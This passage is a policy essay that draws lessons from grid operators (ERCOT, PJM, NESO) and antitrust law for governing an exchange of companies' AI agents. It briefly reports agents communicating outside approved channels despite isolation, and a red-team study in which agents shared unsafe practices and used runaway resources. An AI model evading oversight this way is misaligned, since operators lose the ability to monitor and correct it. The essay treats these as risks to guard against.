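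ERCOT had prevented something worse, but the cuts were themselves a disaster. They peaked at 20,000 megawatts. More than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, and some went without it for days because the shortage was too large for utilities to rotate the cuts as planned. The state's health department attributed 246 deaths to the storm, most from exposure to cold.

Some of the cuts also worsened the shortage. Utilities disconnected equipment that produced and moved natural gas because its owners had not registered it as essential, and gas-fired power plants then ran short of fuel.

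ERCOT could order utilities to cut power to millions of people in an emergency, but it had little power to prevent one. Its staff could visit power plants and suggest improvements, but ERCOT could not require owners to insulate their pipes or penalise them for ignoring the suggestions.

Texas changed both ERCOT's board and the rules for power plants in 2021. The old board had independent directors as well as representatives of companies and customers. Several of the independent directors lived outside Texas and resigned soon after the storm. Under Senate Bill 2, a committee appointed by the governor, the lieutenant governor and the speaker of the Texas House chooses eight directors, who must live in Texas and have no financial stake in its electricity market.

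Senate Bill 3 required power plants and some gas facilities to have winter protection. ERCOT inspects the plants, and the state can fine an owner up to $1 million per violation per day. This law dealt with the cause of the disaster much more directly than the change of board did, because a board of Texans would have had no more power over the pipes than the old board had.

Federal rules also changed. NERC's *Statement on February FERC Open Meeting* links two new standards on emergencies and planning to the recommendations of the official inquiry into the 2021 outages. Large amounts of generation failed again in a December 2022 storm. NERC credits better preparation with avoiding similar problems in more recent storms, though it has an interest in its own standards succeeding.

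### Data centres that all leave at once

Data centres have recently created a different problem for grid operators. A data centre protects its computers by switching to its own generators when the voltage from the grid dips. This is sensible for one building, but many switching at once can disturb the grid. On 22 July 2026, after a routine fault on a power line, data centres in PJM's region that were using nearly 3.9 gigawatts switched unexpectedly. The sudden drop in demand disturbed voltage and frequency across the eastern grid, though PJM's control room managed the event safely. PJM (2026) called the switch the largest such transfer in its history.

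Six days earlier, FERC had issued *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), which ordered NERC to propose standards for data centres and similar users by 31 December 2026. NERC must also change its rules so that it can register these users, and present a plan for further standards by 1 March 2027. NERC had already chosen the December date, but the commissioners wanted "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines". NERC had published a review of an earlier mass disconnection in January 2025, almost two years before the proposed standards were due.

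The draft standards cover studies before a data centre connects, the information it must share while running, and the settings that determine when it disconnects. They passed their final industry vote in October and would apply to sites that use at least 50 megawatts and connect at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

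PJM has proposed changing its own tariff from 16 January 2027 to require large data centres to stay connected during brief changes in voltage and frequency, which is known as "riding through" them. New data centres would have to show that they could do this before connecting, and existing ones would normally have a year to comply. PJM already serves about 10 gigawatts of large data centres and expects far more, so it has good reason to act before the national standards are complete.

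The haulage exchange could use the same two routes. A standards body could write rules for many exchanges, and each operator could use its own contract to deal with an urgent problem.

### What would count as a fault among agents?

A grid operates reliably when a sudden disturbance does not lead to failures that spread out of control. An equivalent definition for a coordination layer would define a fault as any behaviour by one or more agents, intentional or not, that stops other participants from using the system safely. Three kinds of fault seem most relevant to the haulage exchange.

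- **A propagated error:** D's agent wrongly reports that a bridge is closed. Other agents repeat the report, and nobody bids on the routes that cross it.
- **Synchronised behaviour:** the exchange responds slowly for a few seconds. Every haulier's agent decides that it has failed and withdraws its trucks, much as the data centres left the grid.
- **An exhausted shared resource:** agents that receive no reply repeat their requests many times a second, until the exchange has no capacity left for anyone.

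Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, use "emergent behaviour" to mean effects that arise from the interaction of a system's parts and cannot be deduced from any single part. In one of their scenarios, trading agents in an electricity market follow one another and make prices unstable. The scenarios show how such failures could happen, but not how often.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Yubin Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared 180 combinations of models, tasks and team structures. Teams whose agents worked separately, with nobody checking their results, amplified errors 17.2 times. A coordinating agent limited this to 4.4 times. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested how teams performed when faulty agents were introduced. Performance fell by 5.5% when one agent directed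 two others that could also talk to each other, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% under two other structures. Adding an agent that inspected messages recovered up to 96.4% of the errors.

These results support having somebody check messages as they pass through the exchange. They are weaker evidence of how much checking would help there, because the agents in each team were working on the same task, whereas hauliers' agents compete. Haulier B's agent has little reason to correct a mistake that loses haulier C business.

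Agents built on different models may still make the same mistakes at the same time. Elliot Kim and colleagues studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models tended to share more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. Five hauliers with agents from five developers might therefore all misread an unusual instruction in the same way.

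Evidence on exhausted resources is more limited. For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira and colleagues gave agents access to email, chat, files and a computer's command line, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail. The paper describes eleven cases, including runaway use of computing resources and agents that passed unsafe practices to one another. The study shows that these failures can occur outside a simulation, but it was not designed to measure how often they occur.

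An operator also can't assume that it will see all communication between agents. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had communicated outside approved channels. Reid and colleagues warn that the people overseeing groups of agents may become overloaded before they can intervene. Some of the operator's limits therefore have to work automatically.

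### An order of powers

The operator should use the mildest power that will stop the fault. The powers below are inferred from grid practice, and the time limits are only suggestions.

| Power | When to use it | Who decides | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission test | Before an agent trades, and after a major change to it | The operator's engineers, under published criteria | The agent passes |
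| Rate limit | All the time, with tighter limits when the exchange is under strain | Software, under rules the board has approved | Automatically, when the strain passes |
| Suspension | When an agent is causing harm that a limit can't stop | The engineer on duty | After 24 hours, unless the arbitrator extends it |
| General halt | When the fault is spreading or nobody can find its source | The engineer on duty | After two hours, unless the board's chair extends it |
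| Appeal | After any refusal, suspension or special limit | A second engineer within an hour, then the arbitrator | A published decision |

**Admission tests.** The exchange could run each new agent in a copy of the market, where engineers delay its messages, send some twice and give it conflicting instructions. An agent would fail if it withdrew all its trucks after a five-second delay or flooded the exchange with requests. Engineers should also test it alongside the agents it will meet, as the market monitor would when looking for collusion. PJM would give existing data centres a year, but that is much too long for agents because their developers may replace the underlying model several times in a year. A month might be more suitable.

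**Rate limits.** The most useful limit would cap the loads a haulier can accept at the number of trucks it has proved it owns. C's faulty agent would stop after 20 loads, and the exchange would not have to work out what had gone wrong. Another could make agents wait a random interval before repeating a request, so that they don't all retry at once. These limits, like a ban, have to apply to the company rather than to a single agent.

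A company whose agent is suspended should still be able to trade through a person. If E's agent fails but its trucks are in good order, E's dispatcher could enter offers by hand. This would be slow, but E would not lose all its business. If the exchange suspects that E itself is selling trucks it does not have, it would need to suspend the company and require proof of each truck before readmitting E.

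In a general halt, the exchange has an advantage over the grid, which cannot pause. Trucks already on the road can finish their journeys while the exchange stops accepting new loads. For the next hour or two, it could repeat the last allocation known to be sound, and people could arrange urgent loads by phone. After that, the costs would rise quickly. If a shipper loses 500 for each load that stays at the depot, an hour in which 60 loads stay there would cost 30,000.

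The exchange would also need to list essential loads before any halt, to avoid repeating the Texan utilities' mistake with gas equipment. A load of diesel for the hauliers' own depots might look like ordinary freight, but halting it could keep trucks off the road after the exchange reopened.

The engineer on duty should be able to order a halt alone, because waiting for a committee could let the fault spread. A second person should have to agree before the exchange restarts, since an engineer under pressure from shippers might reopen it too soon.

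### Paying for a wrongful suspension

Suppose the exchange suspends E's agent and the company for eight hours because it suspects that E's ten trucks do not exist, then finds that they do. With 60 loads an hour shared in proportion, E would have carried 7.5 an hour, or 60 in total. Each load earns 100 and costs 85 to carry. If 40 of that cost is drivers' wages, which E must pay anyway, E forgoes 100 a load and saves only 45. It therefore loses 55 a load, or 3,300 in total.

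It can still be right to suspend E before the exchange is sure. If the trucks don't exist, 7.5 loads stay at the depot every hour, and at 500 each they cost the shippers 3,750. A mistaken suspension costs E 412.50 an hour. Comparing only these two losses, the exchange should suspend E if the chance that the trucks are missing is more than about 10%:

412.50 ÷ (412.50 + 3,750) ≈ 0.10

At that threshold, the exchange would be wrong about nine times out of ten in the most doubtful cases. The rule would still save money overall, but innocent hauliers would lose money, and a small one with little cash might not survive two or three such mistakes.

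The members should share the cost of an honest mistake because they all benefit from quick action. In the earlier example, the exchange handles 150,000 loads a year, so a charge of 0.10 a load would raise 15,000 a year, enough to compensate E for four suspensions of this length. The exchange could calculate the payment from E's average business over the previous month, so the arbitrator would only have to decide whether the suspension was justified. E would get nothing if its trucks were missing or if it had refused to prove it had them.

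Competitors need watching too, because they gain from E's absence. At 60 loads an hour, B, C and D take E's share. At 75 loads an hour, the four cheaper hauliers have enough trucks when E is present, 80 in all, and the price is 100. Without E, the other three have only 70, so the exchange must also use five of A's trucks, and the price of every load rises to 110. Shippers then pay 750 more an hour, and all of E's competitors earn more. Any of them could profit by sending the exchange a false warning about E. A haulier that knowingly does this should pay E's losses and the shippers' extra costs.

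The fund should still compensate E if the operator suspends it carelessly, for example by ignoring proof E had already sent. Making the operator pay would achieve little, because a non-profit would recover the money from its members. Instead, the board should publish the error and take it into account when it sets the managers' pay. The membership contract has to include E's right to compensation from the start, because E may have no other remedy. In Texas, people who lost power in 2021 could not recover their losses from the grid operator, ERCOT, because the state's highest court has held that it is immune from such lawsuits.

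## Should the operator be owned by the state, and who should regulate it?

The haulage exchange could belong to A, to a non-profit or to a government. Britain's government bought the national grid operator in October 2024 because its owner had a conflict of interest. The regulator has since rated the operator satisfactory at running the grid day to day but poor at handling new connections. The operator's chief executive resigned in December 2026, after months of scrutiny that began when engineers raised safety concerns.

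### From National Grid to public ownership

National Grid owns the high-voltage lines in England and Wales, and it used to balance electricity supply and demand across Great Britain. In 2019 it moved the balancing work into a legally separate subsidiary. But the subsidiary advised on which new lines the country needed, and another part of National Grid earned money by building them. In 2021 Ofgem, the energy regulator, recommended a fully independent operator. Ofgem based its case mainly on this conflict of interest, not on proof that the advice had been biased.

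The government paid National Grid £630 million for the subsidiary, which became the National Energy System Operator (NESO). The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2024) points out that NESO is still the same company, with a new owner and a larger role in planning.

Separating the two businesses took longer than the sale. NESO kept using National Grid's services under a transitional agreement, which was due to end by October 2026, two years after the sale. National Grid had extra costs because NESO no longer shared its central services, and Ofgem's *Funding National Grid’s consequential costs* deals with a plan to cover them through the company's transmission allowance. A government that bought the haulage exchange from A should likewise expect to depend on A's servers and engineers for a year or two.

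### Independence from companies and from ministers

By law, NESO must promote net zero emissions, security of supply, and efficiency and economy. DESNZ and NESO's *National Energy System Operator (NESO)* (2026), a framework agreed between the energy department and the operator, explains how these duties work alongside state ownership. NESO's licences require it to stay independent of companies that might have a conflict of interest, and forbid any arrangement that people could reasonably see as compromising that independence.

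The government owns all the shares, so NESO needs protection from ministers too.

| What ministers can do | What limits them |
|---|---|
| Choose the chair | A code on public appointments, and questions from a committee of MPs if it wishes |
| Approve the chief executive and non-executive directors | They normally follow the board's advice, except on grounds of propriety, process, diversity or national security |
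| Put a representative of the shareholder on the board | The other directors |
| Direct NESO's operations as its owner | A procedure in the company's articles, with approval from a minister or the department's top official |
| Give orders on national security | Generally for exceptional cases, but NESO must obey |
| Set priorities for energy policy | NESO must take them into account but need not follow them in every case |

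The framework also commits the department to raising concerns informally before using formal powers. This keeps small disagreements from escalating, but the public may never learn about a minister's request if NESO agrees to it.

NESO's independence is better protected from companies than from ministers. Its independence from companies is a licence condition, which Ofgem can enforce. The framework that describes its independence from ministers is not legally binding, although the underlying articles and licences are. Ofgem (2025) argues that its oversight helps keep NESO operationally independent of the government. But according to a policy paper from the UK government, Ofgem must also have regard to the statement in which ministers set their energy priorities. NESO takes account of the same statement.

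### Two years of results

Ofgem reported in September 2026 that NESO had met expectations overall in its first full financial year (*End-scheme assessment of NESO’s BP3 performance*, 2026). NESO fully delivered three of its eight objectives and made satisfactory progress on four. It ran the grid safely and reliably, and came close to operating it without fossil fuels for a time.

NESO failed on the eighth objective, reform of the queue to connect to the grid. Far more projects had joined the queue than Britain could use. NESO cut the queue sharply, removing 153 gigawatts of batteries alone, according to pv magazine's *UK grid connections reform mishandled, regulator finds* (2026). But it missed deadlines and sent developers inaccurate offers. The head of a solar industry group said some offers were millions of pounds too high. In Morrisey's *Reflecting on Ofgem's assessment of NESO's performance*,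 NESO's legal director emphasised the other seven objectives.

A more serious dispute concerned the heatwave of June 2026. On the evening of 23 June, the grid's frequency stayed below NESO's normal lower bound of 49.8 cycles per second for extended periods, though it remained within legal limits and customers kept their power. According to Watt-Logic's *Is Ofgem failing in its statutory duties* (2026), leaked internal reports recorded flows as much as 700 megawatts above the safe limit at five points on the network. NESO confirmed that the reports were genuine but called them preliminary. Its letter to the regulator, *Conditions during July Hot Weather* (2026), attributed tight supplies across Europe to unprecedented weather.

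Whistleblowers alleged that NESO had hidden information about the grid's security. The law firm Eversheds Sutherland interviewed 36 witnesses and found no evidence that anyone had told staff to delete, alter or suppress records (EconoTimes, *Britain’s Grid Inquiry Finds No Evidence Staff Were Told to Hide Records*, 2026). It did find cultural and governance problems, including a "significant disconnect" between the control room and senior managers (Young, *Neso boss Fintan Slye resigns as government backs fresh leadership*, 2026). Ofgem is separately investigating whether the grid met security standards, which was outside the law firm's remit, and aims to publish its conclusions by the end of January 2027.

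Public ownership is hard to blame for these problems. The control room belonged to the same company before and after the sale, and nobody knows how National Grid would have coped with the same heat. Public ownership did change who had to answer for the control room's decisions. Opponents accused the energy minister of misleading MPs about the incident (Jones, 2026, *Energy minister accused of misleading MPs over grid safety limits*). In December, another statement in Parliament backed the board's view that NESO needed new leadership. Such attention can force an operator to deal with a problem, but it can also make managers worry about how their records will look. Ofgem is examining whether concern for its reputation affected NESO's decisions.

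### Europe's three options

A government can separate an operator from the companies that use it without buying the operator. In 2007 the European Commission concluded, much as FERC had in 1999, that separating staff and accounts inside energy companies had not ended discrimination. The European Commission wanted the companies to give up their networks. France and Germany, which had large integrated companies, resisted, and the law that followed in 2009 gave countries three options.

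- **Ownership unbundling:** nobody who controls a company that produces or sells power may also control the grid company. A state can own both if separate public bodies control them.
- **Independent system operator:** the energy company keeps its lines, but a separate organisation runs them, grants access and plans investment.
- **Independent transmission operator:** the energy group keeps both the lines and the operator in a subsidiary. The subsidiary needs its own staff, computer systems and brand, and a compliance officer who reports to the regulator. Most of its senior managers must have had no job or business tie with the rest of the group for three years before their appointment.

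France chose the last option. EDF, the state-owned company that produces most of the country's electricity, is the majority owner of RTE, which runs the grid. State ownership therefore does not guarantee neutrality. A government that owns both the exchange and a haulier has the same conflict of interest as A.

An American non-profit grid operator most resembles the European independent system operator, because utilities still own the lines in both arrangements. The table shows each form applied to the haulage exchange.

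| Form | Example | Haulage equivalent | Who might still bend the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate subsidiary | RTE | A owns the exchange but gives it separate staff and systems | A |
| Private non-profit | PJM, MISO | No one owns shares, and users have a say | The largest users |
| Non-profit with a political board | CAISO | A governor appoints the directors | The governor |
| State company | NESO | The transport ministry owns the shares | Ministers |

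### What a regulator adds

A regulator can check the operator no matter who owns it. FERC, for example, reviews rule changes and hears complaints. If the haulage exchange had a similar regulator, E could take a complaint about the operator's ranking there instead of relying on the operator to judge it.

Audits matter more for a non-profit or a state company than for an ordinary business, because neither has private shareholders who lose money when it spends wastefully. NESO passes its costs on to the companies that use the grid. It spent £686 million in its first full year, £4 million less than planned, mostly because it postponed spending rather than became more efficient. Ofgem found no obviously bad decisions, but it rated NESO's value for money below expectations because NESO could not show that it consistently weighed costs against benefits.

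A regulator can also order an investigation. After the June heatwave, Ofgem used a licence condition to make NESO review its own actions, including whether it broke any security rules and whether its records were good enough to determine this. Under Ofgem's *Regulatory review of the operation and management of the electricity system*, NESO's reviewers report to Ofgem independently of NESO's executives. Ofgem can demand more information and interview control-room staff.

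The most contested power is imposing changes. FERC has less freedom to change an operator's new proposals than to change existing rules that someone has proved unjust. In 2017, a federal appeals court ruled that FERC had gone too far by demanding more than minor changes to a proposal before accepting it. The same court had already stopped FERC from replacing the board of California's grid operator. Welton argues that these rulings left FERC with few tools to reform an operator's governance, and that it must accept or reject most proposals whole.

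### Private clubs that make public policy

Welton argues more broadly that America has handed public decisions to private clubs. Market rules determine which kinds of power plant can enter and on what terms, which affects what gets built. Setting those rules is therefore a way of making policy, though grid operators often say they only carry it out. Member companies shape the rules, and neither FERC nor the states have enough authority to correct them.

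In her main example, many states required utilities to buy more renewable power, but two eastern operators pushed for rules that set a minimum price for bids from plants with some kinds of state support. These rules made those plants less likely to win payments in the capacity market. State law meant the plants would go ahead even without those payments, but they would not then count towards the capacity the region needed, so customers could end up paying for other plants as well.

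This example supports only half of her argument. It shows that a technical rule about bids can undermine a policy that voters chose, but not that stronger federal oversight would have helped. FERC itself ordered the broad version of the rule at PJM in December 2019, over a commissioner's dissent, so the states needed a way to challenge the regulator as well as the operator.

Walters and Kleit (2023), in *Grid Governance in the Energy-Trilemma Era*, explain the weakness of this system differently. They attribute it to corporatism, in which a fixed group of recognised interests negotiate public policy among themselves. The operators' founders assumed that the industry could balance two goals, reliability and cost. Climate change added a third goal and brought in many people who had no part in those negotiations. Walters and Kleit would open the process to anyone who wants to take part, instead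 of adding a few more official members.

Welton considers several remedies. Operators could give up some functions, such as capacity markets. Regional committees of states could gain a veto or the right to file competing proposals. Congress could let FERC amend parts of a proposal and reject a plausible one when FERC has a better alternative. She also thinks public ownership or control deserves consideration, and cites California as evidence that political control can bring a grid operator into line with public policy.

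California is also the best evidence for the opposing view. Its governor-appointed board made the operator more accountable to Californians but put off neighbouring states. Welton also concedes the risk that states in some regions would use their added control to hold back clean energy.

Political control might also deter investors, who have to guess what the next government will want. Britain's reform of its grid connection queue partly supports this worry. The government's plan for clean power by 2030 helped determine which projects kept their places, so a battery developer's prospects depended partly on a political target. But private operators change their rules too, and leaving the overcrowded queue alone would have delayed projects that were ready to build. Nobody has shown that state ownership of NESO has reduced investment.

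If the state owned a haulage exchange, a transport minister facing an election might press it to cap prices or to rank local firms higher. The government might also be a large shipper that wants cheap haulage. Foreign hauliers would have good reason to stay away, even if the minister never interfered. If the exchange served several countries, a non-profit with directors from outside government would probably attract more foreign hauliers.

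### When the operator causes the damage

The form of ownership also affects who pays for an operator's mistakes. FERC has accepted tariff clauses that protect grid operators, including PJM, from claims for damages unless they were grossly negligent or deliberately did wrong. The usual justification is that a non-profit's users would pay the damages anyway.

Suppose a software error at the haulage exchange leaves 60 loads at the depot every hour for ten hours, and each costs its shipper 500, for a total of 300,000. If the operator had to compensate the shippers and recovered the money from the next year's 150,000 loads, it would add 2 to the charge for each load. The members would in effect be insuring one another. The exchange could reasonably limit claims for honest errors, as long as the limit did not protect managers who ignored repeated warnings.

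Texas's grid operator, ERCOT, has broader legal protection than a tariff clause provides. In June 2023 the Texas Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that ERCOT has sovereign immunity, which normally stops people from suing a state without its consent. Although ERCOT is legally a private non-profit, the majority reasoned that it performs a public function by regulating part of the electricity industry, and that the state's utility commission directly controls it.

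The ruling covered two cases. Panda, a developer, said ERCOT's misleading forecasts of a power shortage had led it to invest billions of dollars in new plants. CPS Energy, San Antonio's city-owned utility, objected to how ERCOT had handled unpaid bills after the 2021 storm. The court held that complaints like these belonged with the utility commission. Companies can therefore complain to the commission, but it also supervises the operator's work and may have approved the decision in dispute.

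A private haulage exchange would not automatically receive this immunity, but it might later ask for it if a law gave it public powers. The law should settle in advance whether the exchange has immunity, and should preserve a way to claim compensation.

### Who could do FERC's work for agents?

No public body has FERC's combination of powers over shared infrastructure for AI agents. The nearest candidates each have part of it.

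| Body or law | What it can do | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Publish guidance and help industry agree on standards | Any power to approve rules, hear complaints or punish |
| EU Digital Markets Act | Ban very large platforms from favouring their own services, with fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover | Reach over smaller exchanges, and advance approval of market rules |
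| EU AI Act | Set duties for AI models and systems, with fines for breaches | Rules on how a market treats competing companies |
| UK digital markets law | Set conduct rules for designated technology firms | Reach over firms below a high turnover threshold |

In early 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation began an initiative on standards for AI agents. It covers security, identity and the ability of agents from different developers to work together. The initiative could produce the tests a haulage exchange needs to run before it admits an agent. But NIST's standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, and NIST has no inspectors to send to an exchange.

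The Digital Markets Act comes closest to dealing with A's conflict of interest. It stops designated "gatekeepers" from ranking their own products above competitors' and from using business customers' private data to compete with them. It would not cover the haulage exchange, though, because a gatekeeper normally has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Act's definition of an online marketplace also includes only services that connect businesses with consumers, and hauliers and shippers are both businesses. The Act does list cloud computing and virtual assistants, so it could apply to some of the companies the exchange depends on.

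The EU's AI Act sets rules to keep AI systems safe and protect people's rights. If the exchange used AI to assign work to individual drivers according to their past behaviour, the system might count as high-risk and need human oversight and detailed records. The Act doesn't cover whether B's large offers should get priority over E's small ones.

No government appears to have proposed a licence for exchanges between companies' agents, but Australia has commissioned a report on the problem from Reid and colleagues. The report identifies who could act on each risk and describes the gaps that neither individual companies nor voluntary groups can close. It makes no policy recommendations.

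A single regulator for all agent exchanges would need to understand freight, electricity, finance and much else. It seems more practical to have the regulator that already knows each industry oversee its exchange's market rules, and to let a body such as NIST develop common tests for identity and security. A transport regulator could judge whether a deposit was too high for a small haulier, although it might have to hire engineers to understand the matching program. But every industry uses cloud hosting and payments, so a transport regulator could not deal with a cloud company that cut off half the hauliers.

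### An industry body under a regulator

An industry body could write the rules, as NERC does with reliability standards, while the regulator kept the power to overrule it. This would suit AI agents because they are updated often, and a public agency that had to approve every new test in advance would soon fall behind. The regulator could also save its small staff for disputed rules and serious failures.

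The main objection is that a regulator may have only a body's own information to go on when deciding whether to overrule it. After the June heatwave, Watt-Logic criticised Ofgem for leaving the initial fact-finding to NESO. Reporting to Ofgem without going through the executives reduces this problem but does not remove it, because NESO's own records are the main evidence of what its control room did. According to Ofgem's *Review and investigation of energy system operation during extreme heat*, Ofgem oversaw an investigation by Eversheds Sutherland and will also take it into account.

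The operator and the regulator can also both fall behind at the same time. Since a 2019 blackout, NESO has had to report each year on the risk of serious frequency problems. In March 2026 Ofgem suspended that year's report because the previous one and its approval had taken so long, according to Energy Live News. Three months later the frequency fell during the heatwave. A report might not have changed what happened, but Ofgem had let a check on this kind of risk lapse.

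An industry body could also use its head start over the regulator to protect its members. It could write a safety test that shut out small hauliers, who might go bankrupt before the regulator rejected the test. If the regulator could only send the test back, it would then have to wait for another draft.

The power to overrule therefore needs a deadline and direct access to evidence. The industry body could put an urgent rule into effect at once, but the rule would lapse after, say, 60 days unless the regulator approved it. The regulator could also amend the rule itself, subject to appeal in court. Its engineers could read the exchange's data directly instead of asking the operator for a summary. On the haulage exchange, the regulator could then cut the deposit from 50,000 to 5,000 while E was still in business.

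## Does competition law let rivals share a coordinator?

Competition law in the United States and the European Union lets rivals share an exchange but limits how they run it. Hauliers who control the exchange together could keep a newcomer out, and those who use it could raise prices through it without ever speaking to one another. Admitting everyone reduces the risk of exclusion but can increase the risk of higher prices, because every competitor's offers then pass through the same system.

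### Shutting a rival out

In 1889 a group of railways led by the financier Jay Gould began buying the terminals at St Louis. They came to control both railway bridges over the Mississippi, the ferry and the main station. About 24 railways met there, and none could practically cross the river without these facilities. By the time the government sued, 14 railways owned the group, and their agreement let another railway use the terminals only if every owner consented.

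In *Terminal Railroad* (1912), the Supreme Court let the shared system continue because a single terminal could serve the city well. It ordered the owners to admit any other railway as a co-owner on reasonable terms. Railways that did not want a share had to be allowed to use the terminals on terms as close as possible to the owners' own.

*Otter Tail* (1973) concerned a single company, Otter Tail Power, which sold electricity in 465 towns in Minnesota and the Dakotas. When some towns decided to set up their own systems, the company refused to sell them wholesale power or to carry power they had bought elsewhere. The Court held that the company had illegally used its lines to protect a monopoly, and that federal regulation of electricity did not exempt it from antitrust law.

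Later rulings narrowed this duty to deal with competitors. In *Trinko* (2004), a customer complained that the telephone company Verizon gave rival companies poor access to its network. The Supreme Court held that even a monopolist is generally free to choose whom it deals with, partly because judges are badly placed to set prices and terms. Lower courts had built an "essential facilities" doctrine on cases like *Terminal Railroad*. The Court said it had never endorsed that doctrine and saw no need for it where a regulator could order access.

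*Trinko* did not overrule the two older cases. The Court distinguished *Otter Tail* because the utility had refused some customers a service it already sold to others. It distinguished *Terminal Railroad* because competitors had acted together there, and a judge could simply order them to admit the outsider.

If A builds the haulage exchange for its own trucks and admits nobody else, E probably has no claim. If A admits B, C and D but refuses E, E has a better argument but must still prove that A has monopoly power. E's position is strongest if the other four own the exchange jointly and vote to keep E out. Joint owners therefore have a stronger duty to admit competitors than A would as sole owner, even though A would have more reason to exclude them.

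### Raising prices through a go-between

Competitors can fix prices through an intermediary. Foley & Lardner's *Third Circuit revives algorithmic price fixing claims against Atlantic City hotel casinos* (2026) describes a "hub-and-spoke" conspiracy, in which a central company (the hub) coordinates the prices of several competitors (the spokes). The competitors don't need to meet if each knows that the others are following the same advice.

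Suppose the haulage exchange offers its members an assistant that suggests what to ask for each load. It can see everyone's bookings, and when shippers need 60 loads an hour, it tells B, C, D and E to ask 109 instead of 100. E carries 7.5 loads an hour on average, at a cost of 85 each, so it earns 112.50 an hour at a price of 100 and 180 if all four follow the advice. The shippers then pay 540 more an hour. But if E alone asks 108, it fills all ten of its trucks while the exchange still pays 109, and earns 240. This incentive to undercut normally brings prices down, but it disappears if the hauliers let the assistant decide for them.

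The Justice Department made a similar allegation against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to American landlords. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) sets out three links between competitors that its August 2024 complaint alleged. RealPage collected private data from landlords, including new leases and renewal offers, and used it to recommend prices to their competitors. The software had "guardrails" that overrode its ordinary calculations in ways that tended to push rents up. Landlords also discussed pricing strategies at meetings that RealPage ran for its users.

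RealPage agreed to settle in November 2025. It admitted no wrongdoing and paid the federal government no damages. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) treats the use of data in setting a price differently from the use of data in training the model behind it:

- When the software recommends a rent, it generally cannot use private data from other owners' buildings.
- RealPage can train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and the leases have ended.
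- Existing models cannot use this data to identify differences between areas smaller than a state.
- Landlords must be free to reject a recommendation, and RealPage cannot reward them for accepting one.
- A court-appointed monitor checks compliance for three years, which the government can extend by 18 months.

WSOC-TV reported that a judge had approved the settlement, though North Carolina's own case continued. Renters who sued RealPage and about 50 large apartment companies won nearly $360 million in settlements, which a court had approved by October 2026 (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). However, settlements do not set legal precedent, and judges have disagreed about pricing software.

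In August 2025 a federal appeals court in the West upheld the dismissal of a case about Las Vegas hotels that used software from the company Cendyn. In July 2026 another appeals court revived a similar case about casino hotels in Atlantic City. Guests alleged that the hotels gave Cendyn current, private data on prices and occupancy, and usually followed recommendations based on that data. Baker McKenzie's *United States Third Circuit revives algorithmic pricing case* (2026) stresses that the court did not find the software unlawful.

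A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit permits algorithmic pricing case against Atlantic City hotels* calls this a split between the courts and attributes it mainly to the alleged pooling of confidential data. The split may be smaller than it seems, because the Las Vegas guests had dropped their hub-and-spoke claim before the appeal. Either way, five hauliers that independently buy the same pricing agent face less risk than five whose agents learn from one another's private records. The developer of a popular agent could become a hub even with no connection to the exchange.

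Old data is less useful for coordinating prices, but the authorities have not settled on a single safe age.

| Setting | What competitors can use or see | Minimum age |
|---|---|---|
| RealPage's model training | Patterns from leases that have ended | 12 months |
| Reports on meat processors from the data company Agri Stats | Mostly combined figures, without private prices | 45 days on average |
| American grid markets | Bids without the bidders' names | Usually about three months |

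The terms for Agri Stats come from a settlement the government proposed in May 2026, described in the Federal Register's *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026). The company must also sell most of its reports to anyone on reasonable, non-discriminatory terms, so meat buyers can see what the processors see. The American Economic Liberties Project's *Economic Liberties Condemns DOJ for Dropping Agri Stats Meatpacking Cartel Case* objects that the terms still allow sensitive information to be posted publicly, where competitors could read it.

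The Justice Department says the right limits depend on the industry. The most common American lease lasts twelve months, so a record less than a year old might show a rent that somebody is still paying. Haulage prices can change every hour, so three months seems long enough to make a single offer out of date. But an AI agent might still use thousands of old offers to learn how B usually responds to a price cut.

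### Why grid operators can run a joint market

A grid operator's auction sets one price for competing power companies, but each company is supposed to choose its own offer, and the operator does not advise companies on what to ask. Those limits guard against price-fixing, even though a shared price sounds more like it than anything RealPage did. FERC's review of the tariff and the market monitor's checks are further safeguards.

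The tariff gives companies some legal protection too. Under the "filed-rate doctrine", which dates from a 1922 railway case, customers generally cannot collect antitrust damages over a rate that a company has properly filed with a federal regulator. Courts have applied the doctrine to prices set in FERC-approved auctions.

A New York case shows how far the protection goes. KeySpan was the largest seller of generating capacity in New York City. In 2006 it made a financial deal with Morgan Stanley that paid KeySpan more when capacity prices rose, and the bank made an offsetting deal with one of KeySpan's main competitors. KeySpan thus gained an interest in its competitor's sales without negotiating with the competitor. The Justice Department alleged that this kept prices high, and KeySpan paid $12 million to settle. A customer who sued over the same deal lost on appeal in 2012, partly because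 of the filed-rate doctrine.

The doctrine therefore limits private claims but does not stop the government from enforcing antitrust law. In April, the Justice Department (2026) was still seeking a judge's approval for a settlement in an antitrust case about the PJM and Texas power markets.

American hauliers once had a more generous arrangement. A 1948 law gave them immunity from antitrust law when they agreed on rates through "rate bureaus" that a federal regulator had approved. Congress cut the immunity back in 1980, and the regulator ended it for the remaining bureaus in 2007. This history is a reason not to treat approval as enough, because a regulator that lets competitors set prices together shields them from antitrust law without protecting their customers.

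A voluntary haulage exchange would have no filed tariff, regulator or monitor unless its founders arranged for them. Some rules that are routine on the grid would then be legally risky. If the hauliers agreed to share loads in proportion, a customer could call it an agreement to divide the market. Even an agreement to cap prices can be illegal. In 1982 the US Supreme Court ruled illegal an agreement among Arizona doctors on maximum fees, although the doctors said it kept costs down.

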